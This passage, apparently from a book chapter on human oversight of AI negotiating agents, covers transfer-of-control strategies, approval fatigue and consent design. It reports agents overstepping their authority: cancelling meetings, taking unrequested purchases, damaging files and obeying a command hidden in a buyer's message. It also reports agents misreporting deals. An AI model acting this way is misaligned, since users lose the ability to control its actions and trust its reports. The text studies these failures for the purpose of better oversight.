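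- One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The five-minute limit was too short for most of these decisions. Users took an average of about five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If replies are equally likely at any moment, 63 percent of those from office computers would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8 percent from handheld devices and fewer than 1 percent of those about presentations. A Friday that asked for permission while its user was away from the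 office would nearly always act without it.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that can pass a decision back and forth between the human and the agent. They write H for giving control to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for changing the arrangements to gain time. The old rule of asking, waiting five minutes and then acting was H(5)A. Under HDHA, Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and decide only if the user still hasn't answered.

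To choose a strategy, the new version compared the likely harm of a wrong decision with the harm of keeping everyone waiting. It considered the whole sequence in advance, so it would choose one long postponement over many short ones. It also treated each postponement as more harmful than the last and never made more than three. Users could add their own rules, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

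Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and found that Friday asked most often when the penalty was in the middle of the range. If the penalty was low, a mistake hardly mattered, and if it was very high, leaving the meeting alone was clearly the right choice.

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of these delays without asking. None of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, who knew how it worked and could write suitable rules for it.

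The system also led some people to arrive a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) looked back on the project and drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

### How long the agent should wait

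The best waiting time follows from the formula that Scerri and colleagues give for asking a person and then taking control back. Let H be the value of the person's decision, A the value of the agent's, and W(t) the total cost of delaying until time t. If the agent waits until time T and then decides, the expected value is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[H − W(t)] dt + S(T)[A − W(T)]

where p(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment and S(T) is the chance that none has come by T. The first part covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide. Differentiating with respect to T gives

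V′(T) = p(T)(H − A) − S(T)W′(T)

Dividing by S(T) turns p(T) into the reply rate r, which measures how likely a person who hasn't answered yet is to answer now. The agent should keep waiting as long as

r(H − A) > W′(T)

The left side is what a little more waiting can be expected to gain, and the right side is what it costs. Suppose the bicycle seller answers at a rate of 0.2 per hour, or once every five hours on average. Her decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 7, and the cost of delay is 0.05t², because the buyer gets more impatient as time passes. The marginal cost is then 0.1t, and the waiting should stop when

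0.2 × (10 − 7) = 0.1T

which gives T = 6 hours.

| Longest wait | Chance that she answers in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.00 |
| 1 hour | 18% | 7.50 |
| 6 hours | 70% | 8.25 |
| 12 hours | 91% | 8.00 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 7.50 |

Waiting too long does less harm here than acting too early. A 12-hour limit loses 0.25 compared with the best limit, while a one-hour limit loses 0.75. If the agent knew the seller's wants better and its own decision were worth 9, it should wait only two hours.

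The agent needs a time limit on waiting only if the hourly loss from delay increases or a reply becomes less likely. If the loss stayed at 0.5 per hour, the expected gain of 0.6 would always be larger, and the agent should wait until the reply arrives. If it stayed at 0.7, the agent should not wait at all.

In practice, a reply often becomes less likely over time, because a long silence suggests that the seller is asleep or has no signal. If the agent concludes after four hours that her reply rate has fallen to 0.1, the expected gain drops to 0.3 per hour while the marginal cost is already 0.4, so it should decide immediately. Friday could estimate the reply rate more directly because it could tell whether its user was in the office.

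The agent can also ask the buyer for more time. Suppose that six hours have passed without a reply and that the buyer, once asked, is as patient as he was at the start. The calculation then starts over, and being able to wait is again worth 1.25 more than deciding at once. The agent should ask for the extension if it would lose less than that by asking, for example in goodwill. Scerri and colleagues found that asking for more time is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra hours don't help if the person never answers or would have answered within minutes anyway.

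Electric Elves served colleagues who wanted their meetings to work, but a buyer may gain from shortening the time an agent waits for the seller's answer. If he falsely says that his offer expires in an hour and the agent believes him, it will wait only an hour before deciding without her. There is only an 18 percent chance that she will have answered by then.

The agent can also decide too early on its own. As with the earlier method for deciding when to ask a question, an agent with high confidence in a wrong estimate of what the seller wants will calculate little benefit from her answer. Scerri and colleagues also assumed that the user's answers were always correct, but someone reading a message between meetings may answer incorrectly.

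### What people want to keep

These calculations treat bargaining as a means to a good deal, but some people enjoy it, and others want to do certain things themselves even if an agent could do them better. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults in the United States how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of them. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

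| Area | Average rating | Would hand over the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people chose to hand over the entire task in 15.0 percent of cases and none of it in 16.0 percent. Their answers were strongly related to their trust in the AI. After allowing for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a rating 0.47 points higher.

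People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand over less, even at the same level of trust. The effect was small, at 0.08 points for each step on a five-point scale of worry. Better agents would not necessarily remove it, because someone who loves planning holidays may trust an agent completely and still want to choose the hotel.

When describing how they wanted the AI to work, people asked it to carry out the task in 48.0 percent of answers and to help or work alongside them in 66.2 percent. About a quarter of answers included both requests. One person wanted an AI to find and arrange appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy". However, people explicitly asked for approval, review or some other form of final control in only 8.8 percent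 of answers. Some may have taken such control for granted, but most didn't appear to be preoccupied with it.

The survey is a limited guide to negotiation. Its tasks were hypothetical, and people might become less willing to delegate after an agent overpaid on their behalf, or more willing after it saved them an afternoon on the phone. Most of the participants also already used AI often. None of the 45 tasks was specifically about bargaining. The closest were booking travel, scheduling appointments, dealing with customer service and drafting requests for a pay adjustment.

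Still, players in the chip game may have had good reason to prefer a mode that didn't perform best, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a mismatch. A gain of 16 percent on an average bonus of $4.50 comes to roughly 70 cents for a session of nearly an hour, and making her own trades may have been worth that much to a player. Many players also had no way of knowing that the delegate would earn them more, so their choice doesn't show what they would have paid for control.

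People can also make this choice separately for each part of a negotiation. Claudia could let her agent bargain over the room rate, use it as an advisor on dates and choose the destination herself. In a group, though, the parts one person keeps may hold up the others. If Ritchie loves comparing hotels but looks at the list once a day, Claudia and Tina have to wait for him. His agent should take their waiting into account when it weighs a delay, as Friday did for colleagues in a meeting room. The friends could then let him take his time over the hotels while his agent settles the dates.

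## Approving, refusing and choosing the final deal

The friends are committed to a holiday only once somebody accepts it, however they divide the bargaining. This final decision can take five main forms, each giving Claudia a different kind of influence.

| Form of decision | What Claudia can do | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one deal | Accept holiday B at $900 or refuse it | Change the price or dates without more bargaining |
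| Choosing from a menu | Pick A at $800 or B at $900, both of which the others would accept | Add a third holiday |
| Veto within a time limit | Stop the deal by objecting before the deadline | Stop it afterwards |
| Group vote | Vote for or against | Stop a deal that enough of the others support |
| Unanimous consent | Block any deal | Push through a deal that somebody else refuses |

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) studied a similar arrangement, in which governments negotiate treaties that their legislatures must then approve. Both sides have to approve the same text, so he counts any amendment as a rejection unless the other side agrees to it too. If Claudia wants holiday B to start a week later, she has to refuse the deal and send her agent back to negotiate. She is therefore choosing between this deal and whatever follows a refusal, which may be no deal.

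A menu makes errors in her profile less harmful. Small changes in her weights were enough to reverse the order of A and B, but an agent that offers her both doesn't need exact weights.

If a person doesn't reply by the deadline, a deal that needs their approval lapses, while a deal they can only veto goes ahead. Suppose Claudia takes an hour on average to answer her phone, like the Electric Elves users with handheld devices, and is equally likely to answer at any moment until she does. With a one-hour deadline, there is a 37 percent chance that she won't reply in time.

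A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, asks what "deny" means when the agent can achieve the same result another way. The bicycle seller who refuses $160 may want more money, distrust this buyer, or have decided to keep the bicycle. If her agent assumes she wants more money, it may bring her a $165 offer from the same buyer even though she distrusts him or no longer wants to sell.

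### How the right to refuse changes the price

A consent step affects the bargaining before anybody uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. He describes a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller may not believe him if he just declares this limit. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, a seller who knows this and has made no such commitment himself can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

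Suppose two software agents bargain over an item that costs the seller nothing and is worth 100 to the buyer. If nothing interferes, they split the surplus equally and settle on a price of 50.

- **A known limit.** The seller's agent knows that the buyer will refuse any price above 40. The agents can no longer agree on 50, so they settle on 40, the closest price the buyer would approve. The buyer gains 60 instead of 50.
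- **A known limit and a higher cost.** The item costs the seller 45. No price is both high enough for the seller and low enough for the buyer, so there is no deal. Without the limit, they would have settled on 72.50 and gained 27.50 each.
- **An unknown limit.** The item again costs the seller nothing. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, and the seller's agent can make only one offer.

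In the third case, the chance that the buyer approves a price p between 20 and 60 is (60 − p)/40, so the seller expects to earn p(60 − p)/40. This is highest at a price of 30.

| Price asked | Chance of approval | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| 30 | 75% | 22.50 |
| 40 | 50% | 20.00 |
| 50 | 25% | 12.50 |

The buyer refuses one time in four, and both sides then get nothing. If the buyer had no such limit, the same seller could ask for almost 100 in a single final offer. The uncertain limit therefore lowers the price a great deal, but it also prevents a quarter of the sales.

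These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know the cost and the item's value, a refusal ends the negotiation, and the agents treat 40 as a ceiling on the price rather than as the item's worth to the buyer. If they thought the item was worth only 40 to the buyer, an equal split would give a price of 20.

The most doubtful assumption is that the buyer would refuse. A buyer who judges the deal on its merits would approve a price of 50 for an item worth 100, and would also approve 90. The limit works only if the seller believes the buyer will stick to it, and most buyers can raise it by tapping a screen. Schelling notes that an agent's instructions strengthen its position when they are hard to change and the other side can see this. An overnight delay before a looser limit takes effect might therefore make the original limit more convincing, and could also protect the participant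 from a hasty concession.

Both sides can use this tactic, however. If the buyer's software locks in a maximum of 40 at the same moment that the seller's locks in a minimum of 60, no deal is possible and they lose a surplus of 100. Schelling describes the same danger with binding offers that cross in the post.

Evidence from diplomacy supports only a qualified version of the theory. Hug and Koenig (2002) say that a well-known set of case studies found hardly any general support for Putnam's simple hypothesis. According to Koenig and Slapin (2004), Milner and Rosendorff later concluded from theoretical work that a tough legislature can help its government in negotiations as long as it isn't too tough. The example with a cost of 45 shows why.

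### Bluffs and deals reopened at the last moment

An agent can claim a limit that its participant never set. Putnam gives the diplomatic version, "I could never get it accepted at home", and points out that negotiators have a reason to exaggerate such constraints. In the example with an unknown limit, every buyer's agent would gain if the seller believed that the limit was 20. If sellers believed this claim, all buyers' agents would make it, so an unsupported claim should hardly affect the price. The PRESENT games showed that language models make such claims anyway.

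Putnam suggests the more convincing tactic of submitting a trial deal for approval and letting it fail. A buyer's agent could forward an offer of 45 to the buyer and show the seller her refusal. The buyer should know that the refusal is meant only to persuade the seller, or she may reject a deal she would have been glad to get.

The negotiation software could also certify a locked limit to the other side. Unlike the leaks in Liu's benchmark, this wouldn't reveal the worst deal the participant would accept, because the buyer would certify the limit of 40 without disclosing a willingness to pay 100.

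If the seller doesn't believe in a firm limit but does doubt that the buyer will approve, the consent step can work against the buyer. Suppose the seller would take 50 from somebody certain to pay. This buyer has a one-in-five chance of refusing at the end, and a failed deal leaves the seller 10 out of pocket. To do equally well, the seller needs a price p for which

0.8p − 0.2 × 10 = 50

which gives 65. Putnam adds that the other side has a reason to feign such doubts in order to get a better offer.

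A participant may also refuse a deal she likes, hoping for a better one. For example, the agents might settle on 50, and the seller might then turn other buyers away. If the buyer's agent now reports that its participant will approve only 45, she may really have refused 50, or the agent may have planned this all along. Putnam distinguishes negotiators who choose to break a promise from those who can't get it approved, and he observes that the other side often can't tell which has happened.

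Other countries had reason to doubt American trade negotiators after Congress failed to approve part of a deal they had made. A 1974 law reassured those countries by guaranteeing a straight yes-or-no vote in Congress, and set up committees through which industries could advise the negotiators in advance. Software agents could likewise consult their participants in advance by asking them to approve a range of prices before the final round. The seller could also keep other buyers waiting until the approval arrives, but some would leave.

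### When a whole group has to approve

The approval rule also affects what deal a group can get from an outsider. Suppose the three friends want to rent a flat, and Claudia would pay at most $40 a night, Tina $50 and Ritchie $70. The landlord can charge each of them up to $50 if two must approve, but only up to $40 if all three must. However, if he won't take less than $45 each, they can rent the flat only under the majority rule.

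*Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) shows in a formal model that a group can win a larger share of the surplus by requiring more than a simple majority to approve a deal, but a minority may then reject a deal worth having. A stricter rule may also protect individual members, since a simple majority would let Claudia and Ritchie approve a flat where Tina always has to sleep on the sofa. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo) finds that raising the threshold increases a group's total share and makes the division within the group more equal.

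Disagreement within a group can make it easier to reach a deal. Putnam shows this with a divided electorate, but his example also works with three friends. Suppose Claudia would take holiday A but would rather stay at home than take B, and Tina feels the reverse. Ritchie prefers B but would take either. In a yes-or-no majority vote, A would pass with votes from Claudia and Ritchie, and B would pass with votes from Tina and Ritchie. A travel agent could therefore sell them whichever holiday it had left. If the vote had to be unanimous, neither would pass.

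### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

Refusing is much safer when there is already a deal to fall back on. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed that parties first reach an agreement in the usual way and then let a neutral helper look for a better one. The replacement takes effect only if both accept it; otherwise the first deal stands. Raiffa called this a *post-settlement settlement*.

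The first deal also makes it safer to share secrets. Suppose the bicycle seller is moving house on Saturday. If the buyer learns this while they are haggling, he will offer less. Once they have agreed on $160, she can tell the helper, who may find that the buyer would like to collect the bicycle on Friday anyway. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2020 experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers bidding for a contract knew which project location the buyer would value most. When asked before the auction, 42 percent of suppliers recommended that location, but 94 percent of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards.

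Earlier software for improving a deal after settlement achieved little. In a 1997 study by Rangaswamy and Shell, 14 pairs reached the post-settlement stage with a deal that could be improved. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. In the large Inspire study, only 52 of the 163 pairs entered that stage. These systems relied on outdated preferences. They also required the pairs to bargain with each other again, which Rangaswamy and Shell's participants found uncomfortable.

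In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko ran an experiment that removed that second round of bargaining. They call the neutral helper an *information fiduciary*, a third party that hears both sides' secrets and must not use them against either. Each of the 344 participants played either a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake or a small-business owner who wanted it. After a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side for three minutes. It could read their chat and their agreement, but not the private instructions describing each role. A second agent then used the two interviews to write a replacement deal. Each person saw the old and new deals side by side and decided alone.

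Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs, only one did in nine, and neither did in one. In total, 139 of the 150 people accepted, or 93 percent. Participants with the helper also rated their agreement as fairer, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.84, but not noticeably clearer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals included terms besides the price. All 75 replacements did, and 70 of them covered payment arrangements and 65 covered the handover of the domain.

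Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as a sign that the helper routinely found deals that were better for at least one side and worse for neither. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because nobody scored the deals against what each role needed. Since the price was unchanged in nearly every case, people had little reason to object to an extra clause about transfer fees, though they had some reason to read it because their bonus depended on the final agreement. They knew from the start that an AI would look for improvements, but they don't seem to have left such terms for it to add, since the pairs expecting the helper included extra terms slightly more often than the pairs without one.

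Some ideas may have come from the interviews rather than from the people interviewed. Publicity for the other party came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people with a clear position plainly wanted it.

Getting everyone's consent would be harder in a larger group. If each person independently accepts 93 percent of drafts, a group of three will unanimously accept 80 percent of them, and a group of ten only 48 percent. Participants in the experiment couldn't amend the draft. Letting ten people amend it might save some deals they would otherwise refuse, but it would bring back the bargaining that the draft was meant to avoid.

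### Approving out of habit

A 93 percent acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that people clicked without reading. The best evidence on this comes from programming assistants, which ask for permission many times a day. Researchers can plant a bad request among the real ones to see whether people approve it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or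 more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, even the early figure is very low, so repetition can't be the whole explanation, and many people apparently weren't reading closely from the start.

Some of them may not have understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Similarly, a consent screen that shows the bicycle seller only "accept offer 4" leaves out the terms of the deal.

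In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, across 11,429 reviews.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of the agents' code rose more in line with each reviewer's experience than with the passage of time, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since a reviewer who approves something has less to comment on. The agents were also improving, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code,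 so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Claudia's agent might conclude from ten quick approvals that she likes early flights, when she may only have been impatient.

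Evidence on the design of the button is older and less direct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 in which people accepted consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Whether people get a prompt at all may be a more important default. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of its coding agent's users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans have used the automatic check by default.

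People may examine deals more carefully than commands. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the same coding agent presents for whole tasks. Some of these rejections are probably requests for improvement, but they suggest that people can still say no to a proposal they understand and care about. Someone selling one bicycle has little chance to form a habit of approving automatically, but the risk is greater for someone whose agent buys groceries and books meetings every day.

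### Asking only about exceptions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to prevent fatigue by asking people for approval less often. People can approve a whole plan once or permanently allow an action, but permanent permission gradually widens what the agent can do unsupervised. Only screening by risk, which shows people just the dangerous cases, seemed likely to provide both safety and few interruptions. As of May 2026, the paper found no commercial product using this method, though Anthropic's automatic check comes close.

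In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, who had no software background, went through a day of email and travel with a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a language model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

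| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Neither way of reducing the prompts made people more careful. The group that wrote its own rules did worst, although only its difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. These people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had postponed most decisions. They didn't reliably save time either, counting the time they spent writing rules. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

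It is unclear why people approved so much more after writing "ask" rules. Those who had chosen "never" for private data didn't see those requests, so the people who answered them were more permissive. This may explain part of the difference, but 31 of 35 people saw the lounge pass request, and 19 of them approved it, compared with 11 of 34 in the group asked to approve every request. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel protected. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

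Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because it seemed useful, so the blocking rate doesn't measure what people wanted. Eighteen actions may also be too few to cause fatigue, so the test can't show how fewer prompts would affect someone who answers hundreds.

For negotiations, the result favours rules that decide some offers without asking the person. The bicycle seller's auto-accept threshold does this for any offer above $200, whereas an instruction to ask about every offer would still leave her to review them all. Exceptions are also harder to recognise in a deal than in a list of computer commands. A reviewing program can check that a price is within a person's limits, but not whether Claudia would regret the remote village. A participant who sees only exceptions therefore relies on the reviewer to decide what counts as one. *How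 Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

A series of harmless deals can also add up to a bad one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that judging an action may require information from outside that action. Claudia might approve a cheap flight on Monday, a deposit on Tuesday and a hire car on Wednesday, each within her limit, and find that the holiday costs more than she can afford. An approval screen should therefore show the total so far, even though this makes the screen longer.

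### Comparing offers and choosing first

The consent screen could also show the best offer the agent turned down. If the bicycle seller saw "$160" next to "$175 with the lock, which your agent refused", she would discover the offer her agent had failed to report and have a reason to hesitate. The comparison takes only a few seconds, but the refused offer may have expired by then, so she might regret losing it without being able to accept it.

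Somebody also has to decide which refused offer was best. If the software ranks the offers by Claudia's profile, an error in the profile will hide the one she would have liked. The software could show her the best offer under each of two sets of weights, but this would make the screen more crowded. A buyer can also exploit the display by first offering $90 to make $150 look generous, so the screen should compare the deal with the best refused offer, not just the first.

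People may still follow the software when it gives them more than one option. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. The comparison used only 122 questions, so the difference between the two gains is uncertain, but it suggests that an agent's short list of options helps least when the agent has misjudged the situation.

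Another remedy is to have participants choose before they see the agent's recommendation. Claudia would see holidays A and B without a ranking, pick one, and only then learn which her agent favours. If they disagree, her profile may be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on such *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts automatic acceptance by withholding information or requiring a judgement first. In single decisions it has reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations have. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

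People who choose before seeing the agent's decision may still change their minds once they see it, as some participants in the Singapore workshops did. But a system that records the first choice can show the change and prompt the person to explain it.

None of these methods is useful if it only makes people refuse more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. When participants overrode its advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding the advice at random would introduce three errors for every correction, so the participants' judgement may not have been much better than chance. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. A fair test of a consent screen would therefore include both good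 and bad deals and count the mistakes people make with each.

The main drawback of making people think is that they dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the methods that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Claudia might put up with this once a year for a holiday, but if her agent asked her to rank six brands of washing powder before revealing its choice, she would probably try to turn the question off.

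## Whether the final say amounts to control

Even if Claudia thinks hard before she taps "approve", she is judging a deal that other people and programs have put together. The case for saying that she still controls the outcome runs like this:

1. Nothing binds Claudia unless she consents to it.
2. She understands what she approves.
3. She can afford to refuse.
4. Nobody has narrowed her options beforehand.
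5. So she controls the outcome.

The conclusion is reasonable if all four premises hold, but any of them can fail while the approval button works perfectly.

### Deals that bind without approval

The consent step is a feature of the software, and contract law doesn't generally require one. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to enact, finished one on automated contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court can't treat a contract as invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The guide describes such systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so the agent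 can't be a party to the deal.

These rules cover offers as well as acceptances. If the bicycle seller's agent writes that she will take $160 and the buyer agrees, she may have a contract before she has seen anything. A consent step that applies only when the agent accepts an offer would not prevent this, so the agent also has to tell buyers that its own offers need her approval.

Article 8 gives the seller limited protection. The buyer can't rely on something her agent did if she could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Suppose she advertises the bicycle at $200 and her secret minimum is $150.

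| What her agent does | What the buyer knows | Can the buyer hold her to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts $140 | Nothing about her minimum | Probably |
| Accepts $140 | She has announced that she approves every sale herself | Probably not |
| Accepts $15 | The advertised price was $200 | Probably not |
| Accepts $15 on a command hidden in the buyer's message | He planted the command | Almost certainly not |

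In the first row, keeping her minimum secret protects the seller during bargaining but hurts her afterwards, because the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. She could avoid this by announcing the consent step, which reveals nothing about her minimum. Article 8's protection may also weaken as people learn how often agents exceed their authority, since a seller who knows this will find it harder to argue that she could not have expected her agent to do so. The article applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a marketplace could remove the protection in its terms of use.

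### Understanding a deal and being able to refuse it

A participant may misunderstand a deal because her agent misreported it, as some agents did in the PRESENT games, or because even an accurate report doesn't show whether a better deal was available. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI systems should hand over tasks, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish how easily someone can verify a task's result from how much success depends on preference.

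Asking for approval makes sense for matters of preference, such as whether Claudia would enjoy a remote village. It is weakest when the result is hard to verify, such as whether a more patient agent would have got the seller a higher price.

Whether the final say amounts to control also depends on the number of deals. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *span of control* from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to find out how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If a careful check takes six minutes, a household whose agents make 40 small deals a week would spend four hours a week checking them.

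Refusing can also become more expensive while the agent bargains. Suppose a second buyer offers $165 on Monday, but the seller's agent keeps negotiating with the first buyer, hoping for more. By Thursday the second buyer has gone and the first is offering $155. The seller would have turned that down on Monday, but now she is better off accepting it, because keeping the bicycle is worth only $150 to her. The agent has respected every limit she set and she still has the right to refuse, but her best alternative has fallen from $165 to $150. She could have acted in time if the agent had reported her alternatives along with the offers.

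In a group, someone who refuses can also lose the others' goodwill. If the decision must be unanimous and Tina and Ritchie have already agreed to holiday B, Claudia's refusal would keep everyone at home, and she may be too embarrassed to refuse.

### What a proposer can do with a yes-or-no vote

A voter can understand a proposal, be free to refuse it, and still gain almost nothing from having the final say. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their *agenda-setter model*, one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it.

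Suppose a school board wants to spend $10 million and the deciding voter wants to spend $5 million. If the vote fails, spending stays at $1 million. The voter prefers whichever amount is closer to $5 million, so she will vote for anything between $1 million and $9 million. The board proposes just under $9 million and wins, and the voter ends up barely better off than if the proposal had failed.

With the roles reversed, the voter proposes a figure and the board accepts or rejects it. She proposes 5, and the board accepts because 5 is closer to 10 than the alternative is.

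| Spending if there is no agreement | Result if the board proposes | Result if the voter proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Just under 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Just under 6 | 5 |

Both sides have to agree in either version, so the difference between 9 and 5 comes entirely from who makes the proposal. The table also shows that the worse the voter's fallback if she refuses, the further the board's proposal can be from what she wants.

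For Claudia, the proposer might be Tina's agent, a marketplace that decides which holidays to list, or her own agent. The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the voter wants, which gives Claudia another reason to keep her preferences in the private channel. It also assumes that the proposer gains from moving the result away from the voter's ideal. Claudia's own agent shouldn't have that motive, but it can still narrow her options through ignorance, which Anthropic also blamed for most of Project Swap's shortfall. If the agent doesn't know that she loves trains, it may show her only holidays that start with a flight, and she can then approve the best of those but not the holiday she would have preferred.

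Taken literally, the premise that nobody has narrowed the options is almost always false, because something has to reduce thousands of possible holidays to few enough for a person to consider. That person's control depends on whether they can reopen the choice if the options were narrowed badly.

### Whether earlier powers make up for it

However, Claudia also helps to set the agenda before the final decision. She supplied the preference profile, can revise it after a bad proposal, and can ask why somebody rejected the holiday she wanted. In the Travel Decision Forum, she can also make her own proposal.

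In the school vote, a voter who can only ask questions may learn that the board never considered 5, but she still has to choose between 9 and 1. If she can revise her preferences, the result depends on which agent uses them. Her own agent could propose 5, but the board's agent might just use the new information to work out more exactly how far its proposal can be from what she wants before she rejects it.

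A right to make a counterproposal is much stronger. Suppose that after refusing, the voter can propose her own figure to the board, and that the resulting delay is as bad for her as missing her ideal of 5 by 1. She will then refuse any proposal that is not within 1 of her ideal, because she can expect to get 5 by waiting. The board's best offer is therefore just under 6, which she accepts without making a counterproposal.

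A power can therefore improve the outcome even when nobody uses it. This is the best defence of a system like Habermolt, where few people revised anything. But the power has this effect only if the other side expects the participant to use it. If the board has learned that the voter accepts whatever appears on her screen, it can propose 10.

So the reply succeeds where a participant can propose a rival deal to the others, and mostly fails where she can only edit her profile and ask questions. A refusal screen should therefore ask what she would accept instead, and the software should pass her answer on as an offer if she agrees. She may prefer not to share it, since it could reveal how far she would go, but she will at least have made that choice herself.

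### Control without the last word

If final approval doesn't guarantee control, control must consist of something else. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing partly about autonomous weapons, where a soldier might press a button without any real grasp of what would follow. They set two conditions:

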